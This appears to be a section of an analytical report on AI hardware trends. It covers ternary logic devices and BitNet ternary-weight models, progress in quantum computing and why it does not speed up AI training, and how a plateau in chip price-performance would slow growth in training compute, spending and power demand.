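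Brusentsov and Yevgeny Zhogolev completed a successor, Setun-70, in 1970, but it remained an experimental model. In the early 1970s the Soviet government decided to copy Western computers, which were binary, instead of developing its own designs. By then a ternary machine also had to compete with integrated circuits that improved every year. To catch up, it would have needed its own components, manufacturing and software, and the theoretical saving was 5%.

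In 1973, researchers in Buffalo, New York, wrote TERNAC, a program that imitated a ternary computer on a binary one. This was cheaper than building a ternary machine, and they found TERNAC's speed and cost comparable to those of binary computing. If so, ternary arithmetic does not require ternary hardware.

### Recent ternary devices

Most ternary circuits exist only in simulation. Zhao and colleagues report that a version of their adder for 180-nanometre silicon, a process from around 2000, could run at about 1 GHz, but they tested their circuits in software. *A Novel TDMOSFET and Its Neural Network Modeling for Ternary Logic Applications* also simulates its logic circuits. Several groups have built working devices, which the table lists.

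| Device | Working circuits | Size or scale | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon nanotubes with an extended electrode | Inverter, two types of logic gate, memory cell | Channels 5 micrometres long | 4 V |
| Carbon nanotubes filled with molecules | Inverter, two types of logic gate | 560 transistors on a 4-inch wafer | 6 V |
| Layered semiconductors | Inverter | – | 20 V |
| Three-state memristors | Three types of logic gate, decoder | – | – |

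The first row covers *High-performance ternary logic circuits and neural networks* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025), from Peking University. The team extended one electrode over part of the transistor's nanotube channel, so the current rises, falls and rises again as the gate voltage changes. This gives each transistor three usable states. Their memory cell has six transistors, the same number as a binary one, so Etiemble's objection doesn't apply to that circuit.

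It does not solve the noise problem. The inverter tolerates 0.61 volts of noise, or 61% of the ideal for three levels. The team considers this comparable to good binary nanotube inverters, but the ideal for two levels is twice as high. At the 0.7 volts of a modern chip, the same proportion would be only about 0.11 volts. The inverter also draws current even when idle in the middle state, because both of its transistors conduct. Its channels are about 100 times as long as the distance between neighbouring gates on a 3-nanometre chip, although simulations suggest the design would still work at 50 nanometres.

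According to Nanowerk's *Trapping molecules turns carbon nanotubes into three-state transistors* (2026), the molecules trapped inside the filled nanotubes capture a limited amount of charge from the nanotube, which creates a stable middle current. All 560 transistors switched consistently, and the devices still worked after six months in air. This is good evidence that ternary nanotube transistors can be uniform and stable. Problems with stability were the main reason that nanotubes had lagged behind other materials for such circuits, according to *Filled Carbon Nanotube Ternary Transistors* (2026), the paper behind the article. Both nanotube groups also reported results for recognizing handwritten digits, but these came from simulated neural networks.

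The other two rows come from *Ambipolar Transistors Based on Vertical Heterojunctions for Multivalued Logic Gates* and *Reliably In-Memory Ternary Stateful Logic Computing Based on Tri-State Memristors* (2025). Memristors are resistive memory devices like those in analog crossbars.

Ternary CMOS is closer to existing manufacturing because it uses silicon. *Recent Advances on Multivalued Logic Gates* reports that researchers have demonstrated it on an 8-inch wafer, and Zhu and colleagues mention silicon ternary inverters at 90 and 130 nanometres. In the middle state, both transistors of an inverter are off, but each leaks the same tiny current, so the output settles halfway between the supply voltage and ground.

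But this leakage has to be small to save power and large to make the circuit fast. A leakage of one picoampere would take about 0.35 milliseconds, or 350,000 cycles of a 1 GHz clock, to change the voltage of a wire with a capacitance of one femtofarad by 0.35 volts. Making the same change in one nanosecond would require 0.35 microamperes. If 10 billion inverters leaked that much at 0.7 volts, the chip would waste about 2,450 watts.

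Huawei has sought a patent on ternary logic, but a patent on a design is not evidence of a competitive chip, and Huawei has no known ternary processor. The new technology it has put into mass production is "logic folding", which it uses in the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). Logic folding stacks logic circuits in two layers to fit in more transistors, as TechNode's *Huawei's Mate 90 series expected to debut new Kirin chip this autumn* (2026) explains. It does not change the number of values each digit can take.

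### Neural networks with ternary weights

Ternary neural networks are an extreme case of lower precision. The best-known design is Microsoft's BitNet b1.58, named after the 1.58 bits in a trit. It limits most of the model's weights to −1, 0 or 1 but keeps 8 bits for the numbers that the weights multiply. To convert a group of weights, it divides each one by the group's average absolute value and rounds to the nearest of the three values. For the weights 0.9, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.6, that average is 0.5, so they become 1, 0, 1 and −1. The model stores the 0.5 once as a shared scale factor.

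Multiplying by −1, 0 or 1 needs no multiplier, since the chip only has to subtract a number, skip it or add it. The weights also take up much less memory. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) reports that a BitNet model with 3 billion parameters used 3.55 times less memory than a conventional model of the same size and ran 2.71 times faster.

Ma, Wang and colleagues then trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens (*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, 2025). The table compares it with two conventional 16-bit models. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects.

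| | BitNet, 2B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | MiniCPM, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights, GB | 0.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Time per token on a laptop CPU, ms | 29 | 65 | 124 |
| Estimated energy, joules | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.649 |
| GSM8K, % | 58.4 | 56.8 | 4.4 |
| MMLU, % | 53.2 | 60.3 | 51.8 |
| Average of 16 tests | 54.2 | 55.2 | 42.1 |

BitNet nearly matches Qwen's average with less than a sixth of the memory, although it scores much lower on MMLU. Its memory advantage is smaller against a Qwen model compressed to 4 bits, which takes 0.7 GB. On the three tests Ma and colleagues used for this comparison, BitNet averaged 55.0% and the better of two compressed versions averaged 52.2%, although that version scored higher on MMLU.

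The energy figures are the least reliable part of the table. Ma and colleagues calculated them from the energy of additions and multiplications for a 512-token text, leaving out the energy of fetching the weights. At the 5 picojoules per bit given earlier for external memory, fetching BitNet's weights once for each of those tokens would take about 8 joules, compared with 53 for 16-bit Qwen and 14 for the 4-bit version. BitNet's advantage over the 16-bit model would then fall from 12-fold to about 6.5-fold, and its advantage over the 4-bit one would be less than twofold. Microsoft's *BitNet b1.58 2B4T* reports that its CPU software cuts energy use by 55–82%, a factor of 2.2 to 5.6.

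Existing GPUs can't take full advantage of ternary weights because they have no circuits for multiplying these weights by 8-bit numbers. Microsoft's GPU program packs four weights into 8 bits, then unpacks them just before the calculation. At 2 bits per weight, the model's 2.08 billion ternary weights take 0.52 GB instead of 0.4 GB. Ma and colleagues want future chips to include logic for such low-bit operations, but binary circuits can provide it. A ternary memory cell could hold a weight that otherwise takes two binary cells, but this would be useful only if the ternary cell were nearly as small and reliable as a binary one.

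### How large ternary models have become

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* includes a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained with such low precision from the start, and later BitNet experiments reached 7 billion, so the maximum of roughly 2 billion given in Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* is too low. But the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on only 100 billion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that took roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the 5 × 10²² FLOP used for the 2-billion-parameter model. Even the larger amount is only about 1/700 of the compute used in the first section's 10,000-chip training run.

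Microsoft also says its approach can run a 100-billion-parameter model on a CPU at 5–7 tokens per second. That speed does not depend on the quality of the model's weights, and no trained BitNet model of that size is known.

Developers can instead convert a trained model to ternary. This worked poorly in 2025, when two converted models with 7 and 8 billion parameters averaged about 50% on 11 tests, compared with 61% for the much smaller BitNet. Newer methods have converted models with up to 235 billion parameters in 8 to 60 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Companies such as PrismML are also releasing ternary models (*Introducing Ternary Bonsai*, 2026), although their announcements are not independent tests.

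Ternary weights save far fewer resources in training a model than in running it. The training program keeps a high-precision copy of every weight and makes small corrections to it, because a weight limited to −1, 0 or 1 could not change gradually. The ternary value changes only when the copy crosses a threshold.

This can cause trouble when developers adapt a ternary model to a new task. In *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter ternary model on maths problems and then exported it with its maker's software. Its score fell from 58.8% to 0.8%. The software first rounds the high-precision copies to 16 bits, and this moved 96% of the weights that had newly become 1 or −1 back across the threshold. Much of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the exported model scored 47.1% under a more lenient rule. They had chosen unusually small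 training steps to study the problem, and they detected no loss with the larger steps the maker recommends. Saving the ternary values directly also avoided the problem.

### Whether ternary processors show a trend

No performance trend can be measured for ternary processors because no series of them exists. Etiemble found few or no integrated ternary chips to compare with binary ones, and the devices built since are single gates and memory cells made from different materials. The fall from 124 to 93 transistors per adder is the closest to a record of progress, but it compares circuit designs and includes no measured speeds. The gains from BitNet and similar models are part of the trend towards lower precision on binary chips. Going from 4 bits per weight to 1.58 can reduce memory use by at most another factor of 2.5.

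## Quantum processors and their relevance to AI compute

Unlike analog and ternary processors, quantum processors have several years of measured improvement. That improvement is in the length of calculation a machine can finish before errors ruin it, not in FLOP/s. Even under optimistic assumptions, a future quantum computer would be billions of times slower than a GPU at the arithmetic AI uses, and no known quantum algorithm makes up for that in training large models.

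### Qubits and error rates

A qubit is a physical system with two states, such as two energy levels of an ion. It can be in a superposition of both, in which each state has a weight called an amplitude. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities equal to the squared sizes of the amplitudes. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁸ for 60 qubits, but a measurement returns only n ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

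Each operation on qubits, called a gate, has a small chance of going wrong. Gates that act on two qubits are usually the least reliable. In *Helios* (2025), Ransford, Allman and colleagues measured 7.9 errors per 10,000 two-qubit gates on Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion machine of the same name. At that rate, a calculation with 1,000 such gates finishes without an error 45% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, it would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Qubits also pick up errors while they wait, so the effective rate in complete programs on Helios is about 20 per 10,000, according to *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026).

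For years, quantum volume was the main measure of a whole machine's performance. A machine that reliably runs random programs with n qubits and n layers of gates has a quantum volume of 2ⁿ. This exponential scale makes progress look faster than it is. Going from n = 10 to n = 20 raises the quantum volume 1,024-fold, although the program has only four times as many gates. Checking the result also requires a classical simulation, and the computation needed grows exponentially with n.

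*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the operations in the largest program a machine can run with about 61% of the signal intact. If each operation fails with probability ε, the signal falls to that level after about 1/(2ε) operations. The table shows the results for machines from Google (Willow), IBM (ibm_boston) and Quantinuum (H2-1 and Helios).

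| Machine | Physical qubits | Largest program, operations | Qubits it used | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow | 105 | 216 | 6 | 20,000,000 |
| ibm_boston | 156 | 204 | 6 | 310,000 |
| H2-1 | 56 | 1,320 | 12 | 353 |
| Helios | 98 | 1,504 | 16 | 303 |

The machine with the most qubits has the lowest score, so qubit count alone is a poor measure of performance. On the Google and IBM chips, a qubit can interact directly only with its neighbours, so operations between distant qubits need extra gates, which add errors. Quantinuum's machines move ions so that any two can interact directly, which is accurate but slow.

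Proctor and colleagues also used old quantum-volume results to estimate scores back to 2018. Quantinuum's scores doubled about every 1.4 years and IBM's every 2.1 years, so the error per operation must have roughly halved at the same pace. Both companies' scores grew at least as fast as AI chip speed, but a doubled score means that a machine can run programs twice as long, not that it runs twice as fast.

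### Logical qubits

Useful programs need hundreds of millions of operations, and the team would be surprised if machines got much beyond 10,000 without error correction. Error correction spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures groups of qubits in a way that reveals errors but not the stored information, and a classical program works out what went wrong. More physical qubits can correct more errors, but they also cause more. The extra qubits help only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold:

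logical error rate ∝ (p ÷ threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

The distance d describes the size of the code. A code with d = 3 can correct any single error, one with d = 5 any two, and one with d = 7 any three. If p is a tenth of the threshold, going from d = 3 to d = 5, or from d = 5 to d = 7, makes the logical qubit ten times more reliable.

Google's Willow showed this effect in 2024, cutting errors 2.14-fold with each step (Astera, *Google добилась успехов при создании нового чипа для квантовых вычислений*). In October 2026, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues achieved a 12-fold reduction per step on Helios (*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*).

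| Distance | Qubits storing data | Total, including helper qubits | Errors per million correction cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 5 |

Cutting errors by a factor of a million takes more than 18 steps at 2.14-fold per step, but fewer than six at 12-fold. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives the best comparable figure for Willow as 772 errors per million cycles. The last row of the table is uncertain because it rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs. Lavasani and colleagues give a range of about 3 to 9 errors per million.

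The experiment also tested only how well a logical qubit stores information. In a separate test of operations between two logical qubits at distance 5, the error rate was about 70 per million. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech says it is not yet known whether errors will stay low in more complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026).

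The hardest operations need specially prepared "magic states", each of which the machine can use only once. Spider's Web's *Google dokonał przełomu. Komputery kwantowe właśnie pozbyły się największego problemu* (2026) reports estimates that making them could take up 95% of a future machine's resources. Google has prepared such states on Willow with 40 times fewer errors than before. PSM's *Google у 40 разів скоротила помилки під час створення квантових станів* adds that only about 8% of attempts passed the checks, and that the machine as a whole did not become 40 times more accurate.

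Counts of logical qubits are as hard to compare as counts of physical ones. A team from Harvard and QuEra made 48 logical qubits in 2023, which Ferra.ru called ten times the previous record. Microsoft and Quantinuum made four in 2024, but these had about 800 times fewer errors than the physical qubits, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft and Quantinuum shatter quantum computing boundaries with record-breaking error correction*. In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago ran 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits, with error rates ten times lower than those of the physical qubits (IBM, 2026).

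Error correction can still make a quantum computer perform worse overall. When Proctor and colleagues ran their benchmark on Helios with a simple error-correcting code, the largest successful program shrank from 1,504 operations to 40, and the speed fell from 303 operations per second to 4.9. Better codes should improve on this. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* describes one such code, which stores two logical qubits in 20 physical ones.

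### Roadmaps

IBM and Quantinuum each promise a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that corrects errors throughout a calculation, by 2029. Google has no known roadmap with comparable dates.

| Machine | Date | Planned capability |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, two linked Nighthawk r3 chips | 2027 | More than 1,000 physical qubits |
| IBM Starling | 2029 | 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits |
| Quantinuum Apollo | By 2029 | Universal fault-tolerant computer |
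| IBM Blue Jay | 2033 or later | 1 billion operations on 2,000 logical qubits |

The 2027 plan comes from IBM, Apollo's date from Quantinuum (2026), and the other two rows from Tom's Hardware's *IBM is building a large-scale quantum computer*. The best-studied useful problems for quantum computers are breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key and calculating the energy of FeMoco, a metal cluster in an enzyme that converts nitrogen to ammonia. Each needs about 1,400 logical qubits and around a billion resource-intensive three-qubit gates. Starling would have too few qubits for either problem, while Blue Jay might have just enough.

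At the pace since 2018, machines would not reach this level until 2050–2070, so the companies' dates require progress to speed up about fourfold. That is possible because, with good error correction, adding qubits reduces errors exponentially. According to IBM, the US defence research agency DARPA is testing hardware to find out whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 that is worth more than it costs.

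### Why the progress does not carry over to AI training

A fault-tolerant machine would still be extremely slow at ordinary arithmetic. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared Nvidia's A100 with an imagined future quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per gate. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 200 gates in a row, or 2 milliseconds. Each multiplier also needs about 470 logical qubits, mostly to make magic states, so 21 of them fit:

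21 ÷ 0.002 seconds = 10,500 multiplications per second

The A100 performs 195 trillion operations per second, nearly 20 billion times as many as the quantum computer. The training run in the first section used 10,000 H100s for 100 days. The quantum computer would need about 50 trillion years to perform the same multiplications.

Loading data is slow too. If every qubit takes in one bit per gate, the machine reads 1 gigabit per second, compared with 10,000 for the GPU. The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3, at 16 bits each, would take three hours to load, compared with one second on the GPU. The machine would also have to reload them each time it used them, because 10,000 qubits can store at most 10,000 retrievable bits.

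A quantum computer can therefore win only by needing far fewer operations. Many proposals for machine learning offer a quadratic speedup, which replaces N operations with √N. Suppose a classical chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and a quantum computer performs 10⁵ logical ones. They take equally long when:

N ÷ 10¹⁵ = √N ÷ 10⁵

√N = 10¹⁰, so N = 10²⁰

The quantum computer matches a chip running 10¹⁵ operations per second on a task that takes each of them 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. It is slower on any shorter task. On a task 100 times larger, it takes 12 days and the chip takes 116 days.

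AI developers train on many chips, though, and with 10,000 of them the break-even rises to 10²⁸ operations and 32 years. Even if a quadratic speedup applied to the whole 100-day training run, about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the quantum computer would need nearly two years. Splitting a search among 100 quantum computers makes it only ten times faster, because each still needs √(N/100) operations.

The calculation also favors the quantum computer, because it treats a logical operation as equal to a classical one. A search evaluates some function at every step, and Hoefler and colleagues worked out how complicated that function can be if the quantum computer is to outperform a classical one within about two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, the limit is 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication, so even one is too many. A cubic speedup, which replaces N operations with the cube root of N, allows 45,800. They conclude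 that quadratic speedups are not enough.

Faster quantum hardware could change this, since the break-even time equals the classical speed divided by the square of the quantum speed. A quantum computer ten times faster would cut it from 28 hours to 17 minutes. But at the speed of the logical qubits on Helios, 4.9 operations per second, the break-even time would be more than a million years.

### Claims for quantum machine learning

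Some quantum algorithms could offer exponential speedups, which would easily make up for slow gates. Many appeared in the early 2010s, based on a fast quantum method for solving linear equations. They assumed that a special memory, QRAM, could supply the data in superposition. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) explains that without QRAM, loading the data can take up most of the running time and leave at best a polynomial speedup, such as a quadratic one.

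Ewin Tang then showed that part of the advantage had come from the assumption about data. She gave a classical algorithm for recommending products comparable access to the data, letting it sample entries with probabilities proportional to their squares. Its running time matched the quantum algorithm's up to polynomial factors. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out that polynomial speedups, some of them large, remain despite such results. For AI training, though, a polynomial speedup still has to be large enough to make up for slow quantum gates and slow data loading.

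The strongest recent claim is for a method that does not use QRAM. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) prove that a small quantum computer can classify data using exponentially less memory than a classical machine would need. Their method turns each data sample into a small rotation of the qubits, then discards the sample. In simulations with film reviews and single-cell genetic data, fewer than 60 logical qubits performed tasks that required 10,000 to a million times as much classical memory.

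The proof is about memory, however, and a classical computer with enough memory can be just as fast or faster. The number of samples the method needs is roughly:

samples = N × Q² ÷ error

N is the size of the data and Q is the number of times the algorithm consults it. A billion entries, 100 consultations and a 10% error would require 10¹⁴ samples. At 10 microseconds each, loading them one after another would take 32 years. Zhao and colleagues suggest that parallel loading could be much faster, but a follow-up, *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), warns that building the data interface could still eliminate the advantage. The simulated tasks, simple forms of classification and data compression, were also much less complex than training a language model.

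*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a 68-qubit superconducting processor, in which a model learned to produce bit strings from a distribution that classical computers can't sample efficiently. This is good evidence that a quantum model can be both trainable and hard for classical computers to imitate. But a classical computer can do the training efficiently, and only generating the output needs the quantum processor. The team also designed the distributions to have these properties, and nothing suggests that text or images share them.

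Company announcements need even more care. The energy company E.ON reported a 15-fold speedup in quantum machine learning in November 2026, but IBM compared its new quantum chip with an older one, not with a GPU.

### Indirect uses

Quantum computers are much better suited to simulating molecules and materials. A molecule can be described with little data even when simulating it requires an enormous calculation, so loading the data is not a problem. The quantum speedup can also be exponential. Hoefler and colleagues consider these simulations the most promising use of quantum computers. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that achieving broad advantages in chemistry and materials science will take between a billion and a trillion operations.

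Such simulations could help AI by supplying training data in sciences where measurements are scarce. Google's engineers suggested this use for Quantum Echoes, an algorithm that the Willow chip ran 13,000 times faster than a supercomputer could, according to TechSpot's *Google claims quantum breakthrough as Willow chip runs algorithm 13,000× faster*. That speedup applies to one physics calculation, and better data would not make training faster.

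Simulations might also identify better materials for transistors or memory, which would improve ordinary AI chips. But Blue Jay is due in 2033 at the earliest, and TSMC takes five to seven years to bring a new process to full production, so a material discovered on Blue Jay would probably not reach AI chips before about 2040.

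## What a hardware plateau would do to AI training compute

If AI chips' performance per dollar stopped improving while spending kept growing at its current rate, training compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. After four years, the largest training runs would have about a fifth of the compute they would have had otherwise. A plateau would matter more once developers can no longer lengthen their runs or raise their budgets as fast as they do now, which could happen within a few years.

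### Where the growth came from

Training compute equals spending times FLOP per dollar, so the growth rates of the two multiply. According to Epoch AI, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold:

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

This is close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, so each factor's share of the growth can be calculated. Better hardware accounts for ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5, or 25%, of the growth, and spending accounts for nearly all the rest.

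Epoch AI described the same growth in terms of the number of chips and days of training instead of dollars, fitting a separate trend to each for the largest training runs since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The product of these rates is 3.6-fold growth a year, while training compute grew 4.2-fold a year over the same period. The two differ because many models are missing one or more of the three figures. For models that have all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models.

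In both accounts, about a quarter of the growth comes from better hardware. The physical account counts faster chips as progress whatever they cost, while the money account adjusts for their price. The money account also counts longer runs as extra spending, because developers pay more to use chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that run length for the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The cost of the chips in use at any one time has therefore grown about 2.5-fold a year (3.5 ÷ 1.4).

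### Freezing price-performance

With price-performance frozen and spending still growing 3.5-fold a year, training compute grows at the old rate divided by 1.49:

5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.4-fold a year

Over four years, fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by 625, while the slower growth under a plateau multiplies it by 127. The shortfall is 1.49⁴, or 4.9-fold. At the slower rate, training compute takes 5.3 years to grow 625-fold, so a four-year plateau sets developers back by about 16 months.

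Better hardware matters more for the total supply of AI compute. The combined performance of all AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and the 1.49-fold annual improvement in price-performance accounts for about 44% of that growth (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5). If price-performance stopped improving, growth would fall to 1.7-fold a year. After four years, the combined performance of chips sold each quarter would again be 4.9-fold below the current trend, and making up that shortfall at the slower rate would take another three years.

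Sales data support this split. In the figures behind Epoch AI's price-performance estimate, spending on AI chips rose from $22.4 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 76% a year, compared with the 68% implied by the calculation above. However, those seven quarters include the whole switch to Blackwell, so price-performance rose by about 67% a year and hardware accounted for nearly half of the growth in compute.

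The choice of period affects the other results too. The training trend starts in 2020, while the price-performance trend covers only 2023 to 2025. If price-performance grows 36% a year, the low end of its confidence interval, training compute would still grow 3.7-fold a year during a plateau. If it grows 66%, the high end, training compute would grow 3.0-fold. The price-performance estimate of 1.49-fold a year also excludes most gains from lower precision, while a FLOP count includes them. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can get up to twice as many FLOP from the same chips, even during a plateau.

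A short plateau has already happened. From early 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance grew only 6% a year, yet the total compute of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Buyers spent more, raising quarterly purchases from $3.8 billion to $15.5 billion within that year. The industry was small enough then for buyers to increase spending that quickly. The same proportional increase from late 2025 would take quarterly purchases from $60 billion to nearly $250 billion in nine months.

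### Limits on run length

Developers have an economic reason not to keep lengthening their training runs. A developer who wants to finish a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and better training methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of training proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

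This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold a year. The best length is then:

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The largest runs should reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4) unless developers added chips faster.

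A hardware plateau would relax this limit a little, since developers would gain less by waiting. With no hardware progress, the best length for a training run is 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or 10.9 months. That allows a one-time gain of 27% more training on the same chips.

### Limits on spending

Spending is the larger source of growth, and it can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay by Vladimir Nesov, compares the largest training systems of 2022, 2024 and 2026. Their FLOP/s grew about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. This is close to the 3.6-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's trend after excluding the contribution of longer training runs. The cost of a system grew about 2.35-fold a year, to $22–28 billion for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

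At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks will not happen unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success first. Once budgets stop growing, training compute can grow only through better price-performance, which he estimates improves 1.4-fold a year. The 2,000-fold increase he expects between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

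That forecast assumes chips keep improving. A 2028 system on Nesov's trend would need 12.6 times (3.55²) the computing power of the Abilene site. If price-performance had frozen in 2026, that system would cost about $315 billion instead of $140 billion. If budgets also stopped growing, new training systems would be no more powerful than the old ones.

Larger projects also take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use.

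| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 |

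Investors want to see what one project earns before they pay for the next, so longer projects slow the growth of spending. By this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. A plateau adds to the delay because it raises the cost of any given amount of compute. For example, the $315 billion system above is large enough to require a new factory, while the $140 billion one is not.

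So far, lead times have been shorter than this forecast suggested. The 2025 analysis projected that Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building, would arrive in late 2029 or 2030. A newer list from Epoch AI puts it at the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Spending hasn't slowed as expected either. The forecast started from 2.2-fold yearly growth in OpenAI's compute, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

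An older prediction was no more accurate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that training costs, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would soon slow the growth of training compute. It noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the compute of a landmark model from 2012, a 5.3-fold increase each year. Training compute has grown almost as fast since 2020.

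These forecasts probably underestimated how much money AI would attract, but the sums are now far larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five of the largest investors were on course in June 2026 to spend more than their operating cash flow by the third quarter. They can still borrow, and a later analysis listed in the same source found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for Anthropic.

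For now, the leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share will reach 80% within five years. A plateau would slow both rates equally, so it wouldn't change when they reach 80%. After that, the two companies' compute could grow only as fast as total supply.

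For training compute to keep growing fourfold a year at that stage, the whole industry would need to raise its investment 2.7-fold a year if chips kept improving, and fourfold if they didn't. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual investment would reach $7 trillion by 2029 with improving chips, or $16 trillion without them. Neither is likely unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

The table shows how a plateau's effect increases as these limits take hold. The third row uses 70% because the largest cloud companies have raised their investment by about that much per year. The delay is the extra time needed to reach the compute that four years of continued hardware progress would have brought.

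| What still grows besides hardware | Growth with hardware progress | Growth with a plateau | Delay after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length and spending, on trend | 5.0-fold | 3.4-fold | 1.3 years |
| Spending on chips, on trend | 3.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.8 years |
| Spending on chips, by 70% a year | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.0 years |
| Nothing | 1.5-fold | None | Permanent |

### Power demand and the 2030 forecast

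A plateau in energy efficiency would not necessarily increase electricity use. The power a training run draws grows as follows:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (run-length growth × efficiency growth)

The table applies this to training runs and, without the run-length term, to all AI chips sold. It assumes that efficiency would otherwise grow 40% a year, the rate Rahman found for leading chips.

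| Scenario | Power of the largest runs, growth per year | Power of all AI chips sold, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keeps improving | 2.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Plateau, spending on trend | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Plateau, compute on trend | 3.6-fold | 2.5-fold |

If budgets stay on trend, companies need slightly less additional power than before and get much less compute from it. Power demand rises sharply only if companies try to keep compute growing at the old rate. The 2.6-fold figure is a little above the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured for the largest training runs.

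Efficiency gains account for part of the growth in computing capacity at individual data centres. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. That is 3.3-fold growth a year in compute and 2.3-fold in power, so compute per watt improved by about 43% a year. Without that improvement, the computing record would double only every ten months.

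How much this matters by 2030 depends on when a plateau begins. In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether developers could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to save another factor of 2, and runs to become 3 times as long:

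27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 gigawatts

Its best guess was that one company could gather about 8 gigawatts across several sites, enough to make the run feasible. If chip efficiency had stopped improving in 2024, the same run would need 22.5 gigawatts.

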